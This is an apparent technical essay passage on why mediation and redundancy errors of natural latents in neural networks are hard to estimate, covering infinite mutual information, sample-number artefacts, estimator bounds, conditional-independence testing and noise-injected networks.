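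When the observables are groups of neurons, the dependence that Λ is supposed to explain may itself be infinite. Two neurons that compute tanh(aU) and tanh(bU) from one continuous input U determine each other, so I(X1;X2) is infinite regardless of the latent. In a first layer with a strictly increasing activation function, any group with at least as many neurons as the input has dimensions determines the input exactly, for almost all weights. Two such groups therefore determine each other. Any function of the activations then has zero redundancy error, because either group determines it, but its mediation error is infinite unless it determines the whole input. The input itself would be an exact but useless natural latent. Two networks that process the same continuous input have the same problem if each preserves it. Small groups can avoid the problem, since two neurons that each reduce a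 photograph with hundreds of pixels to one number need not determine each other.

#### Finite precision

None of the infinities above would occur on real hardware, because computers do not store real numbers exactly. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) assumes a finite set of possible inputs because this covers realistic implementations on a computer and keeps mutual information finite. But the finite values that replace the infinities depend mostly on the number format. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 13 more binary digits than a 16-bit one, so switching from 16-bit to 32-bit adds about 13 bits to the redundancy error of a typical continuous latent, even though the network would behave almost identically in both formats.

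Estimators also return finite numbers when the true value is infinite, so a researcher gets no warning. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification* advises against estimating mutual information from data in this situation, because the result depends more on the estimator and the dataset than on the true mutual information. The same advice applies to mediation and redundancy errors.

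### The sample-number trap

Suppose a researcher runs 10,000 images through the network, records two halves of a layer, and computes the errors from the recorded values by counting. Each image gets a probability of 1/10,000. Since the activations are real numbers with many digits, no two images produce exactly the same X1, X2 or Λ.

The values of X1, X2 and Λ then each identify the image. The image determines Λ, so H(Λ|X1) = H(Λ|X2) = 0, and both stochastic errors are therefore zero. Λ also determines X1 and X2, so they have no remaining dependence given Λ, and I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0. All the errors are exactly zero, so Λ is by definition a perfect natural latent on this dataset.

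The same argument works for any Λ with a different value for every image. One neuron's activation passes, whether or not the network is trained, and so does a random number that the researcher attaches to each image. Redundancy is even easier to satisfy, because X1 identifies the image and so determines anything recorded about it, including the result of a coin flip. The mediation error equals log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, minus the entropy of Λ, so it depends only on how finely Λ divides the dataset. The error is 13.3 bits for a constant, 12.3 for a coin flip, 10.0 for a label with ten equally common classes, and zero for the random number. The meaningful label has a larger error than the random number because it has fewer values.

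Comparing a latent with a copy of X1 exposes the problem, because the copy also scores zero. Comparing it with a constant doesn't, since the random number scores the full 13.3 bits better than the constant. Adding data doesn't help as long as every sample is unique. The errors stay at zero even for a million images, though they would be infinite for a continuous distribution.

The theorem that a mediator determines every redundant variable still holds on such a dataset, but its guarantee is trivial. Any two latents that give each sample its own number determine each other through a lookup table with 10,000 rows, which has no entry for a new image.

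#### Language models number their prompts

Language models' activations still identify the input, even though text is made of discrete tokens. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in decoder-only transformers, the standard architecture for language models, two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. Each vector is a real-analytic function of the weights (an extremely smooth kind of function), so the difference between two prompts' vectors is zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights with zero volume. The proof rules out the first case by constructing, for any two prompts, one setting of the weights that separates them. Random starting weights therefore land in the zero-volume set with probability zero, and the proof shows that gradient descent doesn't move them into it.

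To check this on real models, the same group took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code and compared their last-token vectors in six models, about 5 billion pairs in all. They counted two vectors as a collision if they were within one millionth of each other, and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. They also took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and extended each with every token in the vocabulary, which gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no collisions. There were also none when they rounded the weights to 4 bits.

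The identification also works in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its hidden states, the activation vectors at each position. For each position in turn, it tries candidate tokens until the model reproduces the recorded vector. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without an error. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which also studies how to reverse GPT-2, notes that all the conditions of the proof hold for that model.

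These results concern whole vectors, but the component along a single direction usually differs for every prompt too. Two different vectors have the same component along a direction only if their difference is exactly perpendicular to it, and for a finite set of prompts, only a negligible share of directions are perpendicular to any of these differences. Number formats limit this, because a 16-bit activation has at most 65,536 possible values. One neuron therefore can't give a unique value to each of 100,000 prompts, although two neurons together probably can.

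### A worked example: the noisy average

Adding noise to Λ removes both failures, because neither Λ nor the exact observables then determines the other. But the result then depends on the size of the noise, and a small example with normally distributed variables shows how much.

Let θ be a standard normal variable, and let X1 and X2 each be θ plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The latent is the average of the two observables plus further independent noise:

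Λ = (X1 + X2)/2 + noise of standard deviation σ.

The average could be the activation of a neuron that combines two readings of the same quantity. The researcher adds the last noise term and chooses σ.

Write M for the average, (X1 + X2)/2, and D for half the difference, (X1 − X2)/2. M has variance 1.125, of which 1 comes from θ and 0.125 from the averaged noise. D has variance 0.125, since θ cancels out. The two are independent, and the observables are X1 = M + D and X2 = M − D. Knowing Λ reduces the uncertainty about M and says nothing about D. The variance v of M that remains satisfies

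1/v = 1/1.125 + 1/σ².

Given Λ, each observable has variance v + 0.125, and their covariance is v − 0.125. Two normal variables with correlation ρ share −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits. Substituting ρ = (v − 0.125)/(v + 0.125) gives the mediation error:

I(X1;X2|Λ) = log₂ [ (v + 0.125) / (2√(0.125·v)) ].

For the redundancy error, X2 has variance 1.25 − 1/1.25 = 0.45 once we know X1. The average contains half of X2, so the variance of M given X1 is a quarter of that, or 0.1125. With both observables known, only the added noise remains in Λ. So

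I(Λ;X2|X1) = ½ log₂ (1 + 0.1125/σ²),

and by symmetry the other redundancy error is the same. The table gives both errors in bits, with the stochastic version for redundancy from one observable.

| Noise added to the average, σ | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no noise) | infinite | infinite |
| 0.01 | 4.15 | 5.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 1.81 |
| 0.375 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
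| infinite (Λ is pure noise) | 0.74 | 0 |

The observables share only 0.74 bits before conditioning, which is the mediation error of a latent that carries no information. At σ = 0.01 the mediation error is more than five times that, and nearly all of it is dependence created by conditioning on Λ. If we know the average almost exactly, a high X1 means a low X2, and the correlation between them is about −0.998. At σ = 1, Λ is too noisy to account for all of the original positive correlation, so some of it remains. At σ = 0.375, v is exactly 0.125, the two effects cancel, and the observables are independent given Λ. When the noise is small, halving σ adds almost one bit to each error, so both errors grow without limit as σ approaches zero.

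Whether a latent passes can therefore depend on the noise scale. Suppose the researcher accepts a latent if both errors are below 0.2 bits. The average then passes only when σ is between about 0.59 and 0.74, even though the neuron is the same throughout. As with I(X;T), rescaling the neuron has the same effect as changing σ. If its activation were ten times smaller, adding noise with σ = 0.1 would give the errors in the row for σ = 1.

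### Latents that generate the observables

None of this happens with θ itself, which has a mediation error of zero without anyone choosing a noise scale. θ is not a function of the observables, so even someone who knows both X1 and X2 exactly remains uncertain about it, with a variance of 1/9. This uncertainty takes the place of the added noise.

In this example, the match is exact. Given the observables, θ is normal with mean 8/9 of their average and standard deviation 1/3, so 9θ/8 equals the average plus independent noise of standard deviation 0.375. The row for σ = 0.375 therefore describes θ rescaled by 9/8, so it has the same redundancy error as θ, which is ½ log₂(9/5) ≈ 0.42 bits by the formula used for the 24 measurements.

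This example has a correct amount of noise, but finding it required knowing fully how the data were generated. For a neuron in a trained network, nobody has access to the counterpart of θ, and the activation lacks the uncertainty that would make it behave like θ. The choice of σ therefore needs some other justification. Synthetic data is an exception, because a researcher who generates the inputs from a known variable can test that variable directly.

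Even θ fails in the deterministic version because it is continuous, which makes H(θ|X1) infinite. H(Λ|X1) is likewise infinite in every row of the table where Λ is continuous. The proof that links the two versions doesn't change this, because it shows only that some other latent has a comparable deterministic error.

### Discrete observables and discrete latents

Using tokens as the observables avoids the infinities. Let X1 be the first half of a text of limited length and X2 the second half. There are finitely many such texts, so a latent Λ computed from them has finitely many values. Its error H(Λ|X1) can't exceed H(X2|X1), the uncertainty about the second half given the first, and its mediation error can't exceed I(X1;X2) + H(X2|X1).

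Finite errors can also be uninformative. If Λ is the full vector at the last token, it identifies the whole text, by the result of Nikolaou and colleagues. Its mediation error is therefore zero under the true distribution, and its redundancy error is the largest possible, H(X2|X1). If the second half has 100 tokens and each adds 3 bits of uncertainty given the text before it, the redundancy error is 300 bits. A latent that copies the whole text gets the same scores, and so does the last-token vector of an untrained network, since the proof also covers random weights. On a corpus in which no half-text appears twice, the measured redundancy errors drop to zero because of the same sample-number trap.

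A latent with few values is more promising, because if Λ has k possible values, H(Λ|X1) is at most log₂ k even if the observables are continuous. This is why the median in the coin example has a small, finite redundancy error and the exact bias does not. The mediation error of such a latent is at most I(X1;X2) + H(Λ|X2), so it is also finite if I(X1;X2) is finite.

Replacing the noisy average with its sign shows the effect. Let Λ record only whether (X1 + X2)/2 is positive or negative, with no added noise. Given X1, the average is normal with mean 0.9·X1 and variance 0.1125, and averaging the uncertainty about its sign over all values of X1 gives a redundancy error of about 0.33 bits. This is both the deterministic and the stochastic error. The mediation error follows from the chain rule,

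I(X1;X2|Λ) = I(X1;X2) + H(Λ|X2) − I(X1;Λ),

which is 0.74 + 0.33 − 0.67, or about 0.39 bits. The sign is a mediocre natural latent, but both errors are finite and refer to the real distribution, without noise that somebody had to add. The choice of where to cut the range remains, and a finer cut moves the errors back towards infinity.

Even with a discrete latent, a researcher who counts raw values of continuous observables will fall into the sample-number trap. Every X1 in the dataset would be unique, so the redundancy error of the sign would be estimated as zero instead of 0.33 bits.

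## What finite samples can and cannot certify

Suppose the errors are finite, as they are for the sign of the noisy average or for a latent computed from tokens. Showing that an error is small requires an upper bound, a number computed from the samples that the true error almost certainly doesn't exceed. Most neural estimators of mutual information give lower bounds. MINE, for example, trains a network to tell true pairs of X and Y from shuffled ones, and its estimate rises as the network gets better at this. If the network learns nothing, the estimate is zero, whatever the true mutual information is.

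A lower bound on the mediation error can rule out a natural latent. If the error is at least 3 bits, Λ leaves much of the dependence unexplained. But a lower bound of 0.01 bits is compatible with a true error of 0.01 bits or of 50, because a badly trained estimator can give the same low reading when Λ mediates poorly as a good estimator gives when Λ mediates perfectly.

### Redundancy from held-out predictions

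An upper bound on a discrete latent's redundancy error is easy to get by training any model to predict Λ from X1 and averaging −log₂ q(Λ|X1) over new samples. Here q(Λ|X1) is the probability the model gave to the value of Λ that occurred. Apart from sampling error, this average, the model's cross-entropy, equals H(Λ|X1) plus the KL divergence from the true conditional distribution to the model's. The divergence is never negative, so a bad model loosens the bound without invalidating it.

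The sign of the noisy average has a true redundancy error of 0.33 bits. A model that uses only whether X1 is positive predicts the sign correctly 90% of the time and has a cross-entropy of 0.48 bits. A model that also uses the size of X1 can reach 0.33 bits.

The sampling error is also small. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, give a standard margin of F·√(ln(2/δ)/2N) for N samples, where F is the model's largest possible loss on one sample and δ is the chance that the error exceeds the margin. For the crude model, F is 3.3 bits, so with 10,000 samples and 95% confidence the margin is about 0.04 bits. The researcher can then state that H(Λ|X1) is below 0.53 bits without assuming anything about how X1 is distributed.

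The samples must be independent, and the model must not have trained on them. A model that has memorized its training data would have zero cross-entropy on that data, which is the sample-number trap again. A high cross-entropy can mean either that Λ isn't redundant or that the model is poor. Some definitions avoid this ambiguity by limiting the predictors to a chosen class. If the researcher added noise to the latent, the stochastic version also requires subtracting H(Λ|X1,X2), which is known because it depends only on the added noise.

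### Why mediation is harder

Suppose Λ is a function of X1, such as the activation of a neuron in the first half of a layer, rounded to a few values. Then X1 and Λ together carry exactly as much information about X2 as X1 does alone, and the chain rule gives

I(X1;X2|Λ) = I(X1;X2) − I(Λ;X2).

To bound the left side from above, we need a lower bound on I(Λ;X2) and an upper bound on I(X1;X2). The lower bound is easy to get when Λ has few values, because I(Λ;X2) = H(Λ) − H(Λ|X2), H(Λ) is easy to estimate, and a predictor's held-out cross-entropy bounds H(Λ|X2) from above. The upper bound is harder, because I(X1;X2) is all the information shared by two high-dimensional parts. It equals H(X2) − H(X2|X1), so we need a lower bound on H(X2|X1), and cross-entropy gives only an upper bound.

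As an extreme case, let X1 be a string of 100 fair coin flips, and let a fixed table assign each X1 another such string, X2. The table is a random one-to-one mapping. Either string determines the other, so they share 100 bits, and a constant latent has a mediation error of 100 bits. But in 10,000 samples, almost certainly no string will repeat, and without the table the pairs look just like independent ones. No analysis of the samples could distinguish the error from zero.

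Trained networks presumably don't contain random tables of this kind, but a guarantee that holds for every distribution has to cover them. Any useful upper bound on I(X1;X2) must therefore rest on an assumption that excludes them. McAllester and Stratos compare a lower bound on entropy to a proof that superintelligence doesn't exist, because the bound would limit how well any future model could predict the data.

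One proposal is to estimate both entropies in the mutual information by cross-entropy and subtract. The difference can be a good estimate, but it isn't a bound in either direction, because both cross-entropies are upper bounds. This method gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for English–German translation pairs. For shuffled pairs, where the true value should be about zero, it gave −2.4 and −2.6 bits. An error of that size is small compared with 120 bits, but much larger than a mediation error that is supposed to be a fraction of a bit.

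### The bias of counting

When all the variables have few values, a researcher can count how often each combination occurs and put the frequencies into the formulas. Chance fluctuations in the counts look like dependence, so the estimated mutual information is too high on average. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (Bâ, 2026) gives the average excess as roughly (r−1)(s−1)/(2n) nats, for variables with r and s values and n samples.

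The mediation error is an average over the values of Λ, each with its own table of counts and only a share of the samples. A value that gets a tenth of the samples has ten times the excess and a tenth of the weight, so every value of Λ adds the same (r−1)(s−1)/2n. If X1, X2 and Λ have 16 values each and there are 10,000 samples, the total is

16 × 15 × 15 / 20,000 = 0.18 nats ≈ 0.26 bits.

A perfect mediator would therefore appear to have a mediation error of about 0.26 bits. The formula is an approximation. With 4,096 combinations and only about 2.4 samples for each, a direct calculation gives a bias nearer 0.29 bits if all combinations are equally likely. Subtracting the correction removes most of the bias. Without a correction, reducing the bias to 0.01 bits would take about 260,000 samples.

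Redundancy errors are biased in the opposite direction. By Bâ's formula for conditional entropy, the H(Λ|X1) estimated from counts is too low by r(s−1)/2n nats, where r is now the number of values of X1 and s the number of values of Λ. This makes the latent look more redundant than it is. The bias is 0.017 bits in the same example, but it would be about 1 bit if X1 had 1,000 values. When X1 has as many possible values as there are samples, the bias becomes the sample-number trap, and *Testing Conditional Independence on Discrete Data using Stochastic Complexity* (2019) gives an example.

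Counting fails long before the observables are as large as a layer. Suppose each half has ten neurons, and we record only whether each one is on or off. Each half then has 1,024 possible patterns, and with 16 values of Λ and 10,000 samples the formula gives an excess of about 1,200 bits. Ten on-off neurons can hold at most 10 bits, so the approximation has broken down. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) shows more generally that counting estimates of entropy are reliable only if the samples far outnumber the possible values.

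*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) runs into the same limit in practice. It labels each input by which neurons are active and counts how often each pattern occurs with each class label. Once nearly every input has its own pattern, the standard bias corrections no longer fix the estimate. The paper reports the ratio of distinct patterns to samples next to each estimate, along with the share of patterns that occur only once. Both are quick to compute and should be reported with every error estimated from counts.

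### A ceiling on lower bounds

McAllester and Stratos's main theorem limits how much mutual information samples can certify. If a method produces a lower bound on mutual information that is correct at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution, then with N samples (at least 50), that bound will be no more than 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 96%. This limit is about 34 bits for 10,000 samples and about 47 bits for a million.

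The reason is a version of the birthday problem. If 10,000 draws contain no repeats, the variable might have any number of possible values from roughly a hundred million (10,000²) upwards. We can't tell from the draws whether it has a hundred million values or a trillion trillion, so they can certify at most about log₂(100,000,000), or 27 bits, of entropy. Mutual information between discrete variables can't exceed the entropy of either one, so the same ceiling applies to it, and binning extends the result to continuous variables. The number of samples needed to certify a given amount of information therefore grows exponentially with that amount.

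Limits on lower bounds matter for natural latents, even though the latent conditions need upper bounds, because they affect the subtraction I(X1;X2) − I(Λ;X2). Suppose two halves of a text share 100 bits and Λ accounts for 6 of them, so the mediation error is 94 bits. InfoNCE, another neural estimator, trains a network to pick the true partner out of a batch of candidates, and its estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size. With a batch of 128, the estimate of I(X1;X2) is at most 7 bits, and subtracting 6 leaves an apparent mediation error of at most 1 bit.

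McAllester and Stratos's experiments show this kind of saturation. For 128-dimensional normal variables that shared 106.3 nats, with batches of 128, InfoNCE gave an estimate of 4.85 nats, which is ln 128, and MINE gave 34.6. The difference of entropies was close at 104.2, but each of its models had a shape that suited normal data, and the researchers had tuned every method against the true value.

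The theorem applies only to guarantees that hold for every distribution. An estimator can still be accurate on a particular distribution, and the theorem isn't a problem when the true value is a few bits. A researcher can still use a lower bound to show that X1 and X2 are dependent, and therefore that a constant latent fails.

### Testing for conditional independence

*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that, in general, no useful test exists for whether the mediation error is zero, meaning that X1 and X2 are independent given Λ, when Λ is continuous. A test at the 5% level must reject independence in at most 5% of datasets whenever X1 and X2 are independent given Λ. If it does this for every such distribution with a density, it also rejects at most 5% of the time under every dependent distribution with a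 density, so it is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time. This holds for any sample size, even when all the variables are bounded.

Informally, suppose X1 and X2 are dependent given Λ. We can keep the first twenty digits of Λ and replace the later ones with a coded copy of X1. The new Λ reveals X1 to whatever precision we like, so X1 and X2 are practically independent given the new Λ. Yet the data look the same to anyone who doesn't know the code, so a test that must never wrongly reject conditional independence can't reject it for the original Λ.

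Deterministic networks come close to implementing such a code, which would be a mathematical curiosity in most applications. The late digits of an activation depend on details of the input, and this is how the vectors from which Nikolaou and colleagues recovered whole prompts carried the full text.

Ordinary independence is much easier to test. Shuffling X2 among the samples shows what the statistic looks like without dependence, and the result is valid for any distribution. Conditional independence becomes testable again under any of several assumptions:

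- If Λ is discrete with few values, one can test for independence separately within each value. In the example with 16 values and 10,000 samples, there are 625 samples per value on average. Shuffling X2 only among samples with the same Λ also shows how large the counting bias is.
- If the distribution of X1 given Λ is known, one can draw new values of X1 from it and compare them with the real ones. This suits synthetic data.
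- If the average values of X1 and X2 vary smoothly enough with Λ, regression can estimate them. Shah and Peters predict single-number versions of X1 and X2 from Λ and check whether the prediction errors are correlated. Their test is valid if the product of the two mean squared errors in estimating those averages shrinks faster than 1/n. It can miss dependence that doesn't appear as a correlation.

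A discrete Λ is the most practical of these for a network, because it also keeps the redundancy errors finite. But the test it restores can only detect dependence. Failing to detect any doesn't prove mediation, since the data within each value of Λ could still come from the random table described earlier. The approximate natural latents expected in real systems also have small but nonzero errors, so a good test would reject all of them given enough data. Applying the theorem on shared concepts requires knowing the size of the error.

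If the observables also have few values, samples can certify that size. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) uses conditional mutual information, estimated from counts, to check whether a classifier's outputs depend on a sensitive attribute once the true label is known. This condition has the same mathematical form as mediation. With few values and independent samples, the estimate comes with guarantees, and its random error shrinks at about 1/√n. Its leading bias is upward, which makes the check conservative. However, if the observables were binned to make them discrete, the certificate covers only the binned versions, which can share less information than the originals.

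### Using a language model's own probabilities

Language models avoid part of this problem. When X1 and X2 are the first and second halves of a text and the distribution is the model's own, the model computes q(X2|X1) token by token, so researchers don't have to estimate it. They can generate texts from the model and average −log₂ q(X2|X1), which gives H(X2|X1) with only sampling error. Samples alone could give no lower bound on this term.

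For a latent that is a function of X1, the mediation error is H(X2|Λ) − H(X2|X1). Any second model r that predicts the second half from Λ alone gives an upper bound on the first term, so

I(X1;X2|Λ) ≤ average of [log₂ q(X2|X1) − log₂ r(X2|Λ)].

The researcher trains a model to predict the second half from Λ alone and measures how many more bits it needs than the original model, which predicts from the whole first half. If Λ depends on both halves, the bound has one extra term, H(Λ|X1), which held-out prediction also bounds from above. Data can therefore certify both conditions in this setting.

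The bound may be loose. If the second half has 100 tokens and imperfect training makes r's predictions just 0.02 bits per token worse, the bound is 2 bits too high. The texts must also come from the model's unaltered probabilities, without the usual settings that favour likelier words. This approach does not help when the observables are groups of neurons, because no model supplies their conditional probabilities.

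A guaranteed lower bound is hard to obtain even here, because it requires the probability of the second half by itself, which is a sum over every possible first half. McAllester and Stratos show that if the joint distribution is known but the separate distributions of X1 and X2 are available only through N samples, a guaranteed lower bound on the mutual information can't exceed ln N nats.

On human text the advantage mostly disappears, because the model's probabilities only approximate the true ones. In *L²M*, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 405B to estimate the information between adjacent halves of passages from old books and Wikipedia. Their direct estimate subtracts one cross-entropy from another, so it isn't a bound. Their alternative compares the probability of the true second half with that of second halves from other passages, and is an upper bound only if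 the model is close enough to the true distribution. They also had trouble estimating the probability of the second half by itself, because it may begin mid-sentence but the model treats it as the start of a text. They corrected for this with word-sequence statistics for the first two tokens.

Both estimates grew as a power of the passage length over thousands of tokens. As the two halves of a passage get longer, a latent has to account for more dependence between them, so a latent with few values will fail as a mediator once the passages are long enough.

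### How the estimators compare

Where no certificate is available, a researcher has to rely on an estimator that has done well on similar problems. The broadest recent comparison, *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026), tested three families of estimators on data with known mutual information, and no family performed best in every test. Some of the data were synthetic, and the rest were pairs of real images that shared only their class or were linked only through their brightness.

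| Family | Method | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour-based (KSG, WKL) | Uses distances between nearby samples | Data with few dimensions; KSG also on 16-dimensional summaries of images | Raw images, which took too long |
| Variational (MINE, NWJ, InfoNCE) | Trains a network to tell true pairs from shuffled ones | Summaries of images, with up to 512 dimensions | Large amounts of information |
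| Diffusion (MINDE) | Learns to remove noise from X with and without seeing Y | Large amounts of information in many dimensions | Small samples; 512-dimensional summaries, where it was unstable |

On pairs of raw MNIST digits that shared 2.3 nats, the estimation errors were 0.40 nats for MINE, 0.51 for the better version of MINDE and 1.36 for NWJ. When the pairs shared 5 nats through their brightness, the errors were 2.30, 0.93 and 3.49. Estimators with errors this large would be unable to measure a mediation error of a few tenths of a bit, particularly if it is calculated by subtracting one estimate from another.

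MINE and NWJ have much lower errors on independent pairs, at 0.00, but an estimator that always returns zero would score the same. WKL behaved this way on the 16-dimensional summaries, where its error equaled the true value at every level from 0 to 2.3 nats. Anyone using it to check mediation would have concluded that every candidate was a perfect mediator. An estimate of zero is evidence of independence only if the estimator has already detected a known dependence.

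The diffusion-based estimator MINDE recovered about 100 of the 128 nats shared by 64-dimensional normal variables. When Foresti and colleagues stretched each coordinate to make it uniform, which leaves the mutual information unchanged, MINDE recovered about 50. Part of the difficulty is that diffusion models are never trained on perfectly clean data, so the estimator has a small noise scale of its own. Its estimates therefore depend on resolution, as estimates did in the information bottleneck studies.

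Flow-based estimators learn a reversible transformation between distributions. *FMMI* (2025) learns one that turns shuffled pairs into true ones, or the reverse, and computes the mutual information from how much the transformation stretches and squeezes space. *A Neural Difference-of-Entropies Estimator for Mutual Information* (2025) uses flows to estimate the two entropies that McAllester and Stratos subtract. Neither approach gives an upper bound on the true value, because the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the flow fits.

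All these benchmarks measure unconditional information, and conditioning adds another source of error. In *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables*, Mesner and Shalizi (2019) developed a neighbour-based estimator for I(X;Y|Z) and proved that its estimates tend to zero as Z gains dimensions, as they note earlier neighbour-based estimates also do. A latent made of several hundred activations would therefore seem to mediate almost any dependence. Their theory also requires, roughly, that no continuous variable be a deterministic function of the others, so it does not cover an unrounded latent from a deterministic network.

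Even without conditioning, neighbour-based methods need very large samples in many dimensions. Mesner and Shalizi cite a bias for the KSG estimator that shrinks roughly as n to the power −1/d, where n is the number of samples and d is the number of dimensions of X and Y together. At that rate, halving the bias takes about 4 times as many samples when X and Y are single neurons, and about 1,000 times as many when each is a group of five.

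### Compressing before estimating

The obvious response is to reduce the number of dimensions first. Butakov and colleagues train an autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few numbers and reconstructs the original from them, then apply a neighbour-based estimator to the compressed data. The mutual information doesn't change if the reconstruction is perfect and the mapping is smooth enough. It is also unchanged if compression removes only noise that is independent of everything else.

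One test used 5,000 synthetic images of blobs and rectangles that depended on only two or four underlying numbers. The classical estimators failed completely on the raw images. After compression, WKL tracked the true values best. The same estimator seemed to return zero on Foresti and colleagues' 16-dimensional summaries, so success on one kind of compressed data doesn't carry over to another.

Butakov and colleagues then analysed an MNIST classifier with a little noise added after each layer, and reduced both the images and the layer outputs to four dimensions. They found several shorter phases of rising and falling information, but no clear large-scale compression phase. Earlier work had put the intrinsic dimension of MNIST images at about 12 or 13, so reducing them to four dimensions probably discards some information.

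The main danger is that compression can discard the shared information. Butakov and colleagues prove that for any amount of information, there are variables X and Y that share that amount, and a linear compression of X that is optimal for reconstruction but loses all of it. For example, one direction in a layer might vary widely but be unrelated to the other half, while another varies slightly but carries everything the halves share. Compression that aims to preserve the activations as accurately as possible keeps the first direction and drops the second.

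Foresti and colleagues found that compression also helps neural estimators, which failed on raw CIFAR-10 photographs but were nearly perfect on summaries from a trained image network. However, the paired photographs shared only their class, which such a network tends to keep. Someone looking for an unknown latent can't count on the summaries keeping the information they need.

Compressing X1 and X2 can make the mediation error look smaller than it is, but not the redundancy error. Compression cannot increase I(X1;X2|Λ), so a small mediation error measured afterwards may only mean that the compression discarded the remaining dependence. For redundancy, a model that predicts Λ from a compressed X1 is still predicting it from X1, so its held-out cross-entropy remains an upper bound on H(Λ|X1), however crude the compression.

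## Adding noise to activations

Random noise limits how much information an activation can carry. If an activation has standard deviation s and we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the noisy value carries at most ½ log₂(1 + s²/σ²) bits about the exact one. When σ is a tenth of s, this is 3.3 bits, and the finer digits are lost. If two inputs give activations 5σ apart, we can tell them apart from one noisy reading 99.4% of the time. At 0.1σ apart, this falls to 52%, barely better than guessing. Errors measured with noise therefore describe only the distinctions that are larger than the noise.

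If the activations have finite variance, adding independent noise to the latent and both observables ensures that the mediation error and the stochastic redundancy errors are finite. They can still be large, because 512 neurons at the same relative noise level can carry up to 1,700 bits. The deterministic redundancy error, which Wentworth and Lorell now use, stays infinite, as it did for the noisy average.

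### Noise on the latent, the observables or both

In this example, each half of a layer again contains a neuron that tracks the height of a flower, but now both neurons equal the height exactly. Height is a standard normal variable. The two neurons are the observables, and the latent is the height itself, which should score very well on any sensible test. The table gives the latent's errors in bits, with σ = 0.1 wherever there is noise.

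| Noise added to | Mediation error | Stochastic redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The latent only | infinite | 0 |
| Both observables only | 0 | 0.50 |
| The latent and both observables | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The perfect score in the first row disappears if the neurons differ even in the ninth decimal place. Such differences would lower the mediation error in the second row only to about 26 bits, because a noisy latent can't account for two readings that agree so closely. The last two rows would barely change, which is the main reason to add noise to the observables as well.

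Two general rules explain the pattern. Adding noise to the latent can never increase the stochastic redundancy error, because it leaves less information about the latent for the second observable to add. Adding noise to the observables can never increase the mediation error, because it can't create dependence between them. But each kind of noise can increase the other error. Too much noise on the observables also removes all measurable dependence between them, so every latent mediates, including a constant.

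The errors in the last row don't go away as σ shrinks, but approach ½ log₂(4/3), or about 0.21 bits. A researcher who accepts only errors below 0.2 bits would reject the height at every small noise scale, even though both halves hold the same number. Adding more noise to the latent doesn't help much. With σ = 0.3 on the latent and 0.1 on the observables, the redundancy error falls to 0.04 bits but the mediation error rises to 1.15 bits.

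The latent also needs noise that the observables don't share. If we compute the latent exactly from the noisy neuron values, it is again a deterministic function of the observables, and the infinities return. This happens when the observables are the two halves of a noisy layer and the latent is any direction in that layer. A neuron in the next layer avoids the problem if we add independent noise to it.

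### Networks that compute with noise

Goldfeld and colleagues built such networks to get a finite I(X;T). The output of each hidden layer is

T_ℓ = f_ℓ(T_ℓ₋₁) + Z_ℓ,

where f_ℓ is the ordinary computation of layer ℓ and Z_ℓ is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every neuron. The final output gets no noise.

The noise was meant to meet three requirements. It should be intrinsic to the network's operation, so that the measured information reflects what the network works with. It should be isotropic, meaning equally large in every direction, so that the results can be related to the earlier ones from equal bins. And it should keep the network close to those people train in practice.

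To check the last requirement, they trained small convolutional networks on MNIST with different amounts of noise added after tanh activations, which lie between −1 and 1. They used eight random seeds for each setting. On 10,000 validation images, the networks averaged 50 errors without noise, 50 at σ = 0.05, 51 at σ = 0.1, 86 at σ = 0.2 and about 2,200 at σ = 0.5. With small σ, the internal activations also pointed in similar directions to those of the noiseless network.

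These numbers are weaker evidence than they look because, according to an appendix, all the networks ran without noise at test time. The counts show that training with noise up to 0.1 does little harm, but not how well a network classifies while the noise is on, which is when the information is finite.

#### The estimator and its cost

The estimator of I(X;T) relies on the researcher knowing the noise distribution exactly. It passes n inputs through the network, records each layer's activations just before that layer's noise is added, and places a Gaussian of width σ on each recorded point. The average of these Gaussians approximates the distribution of the noisy layer, and random sampling gives its entropy. Repeating the procedure many times on a single input, with fresh noise in the earlier layers, gives the entropy that remains once the input is known. Subtracting this from the first entropy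 gives the estimate.

For activations between −1 and 1 and a layer of d neurons, the average error is at most

[8cᵈ + d·log(1 + 1/σ²)] / (4√n),

where c is a constant that depends on the noise. Ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many samples, and the error bound grows exponentially with the width of the layer. Goldfeld and colleagues cite a proof that no estimator can avoid exponential growth in the number of samples.

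The bound is pessimistic for many real distributions. In one experiment on the 12-bit task, guaranteeing an error below about 0.8 nats would have taken 4 billion samples. Goldfeld and colleagues used 4 million, because adding more no longer changed the result. But they warn in an appendix that stable estimates can still be biased, and that no empirical test detects this bias. With σ around 0.1 and a layer of d ≥ 12 neurons, ruling it out in the worst case takes at least 2^(0.99d) samples, which is about 10³⁸ for 128 neurons.

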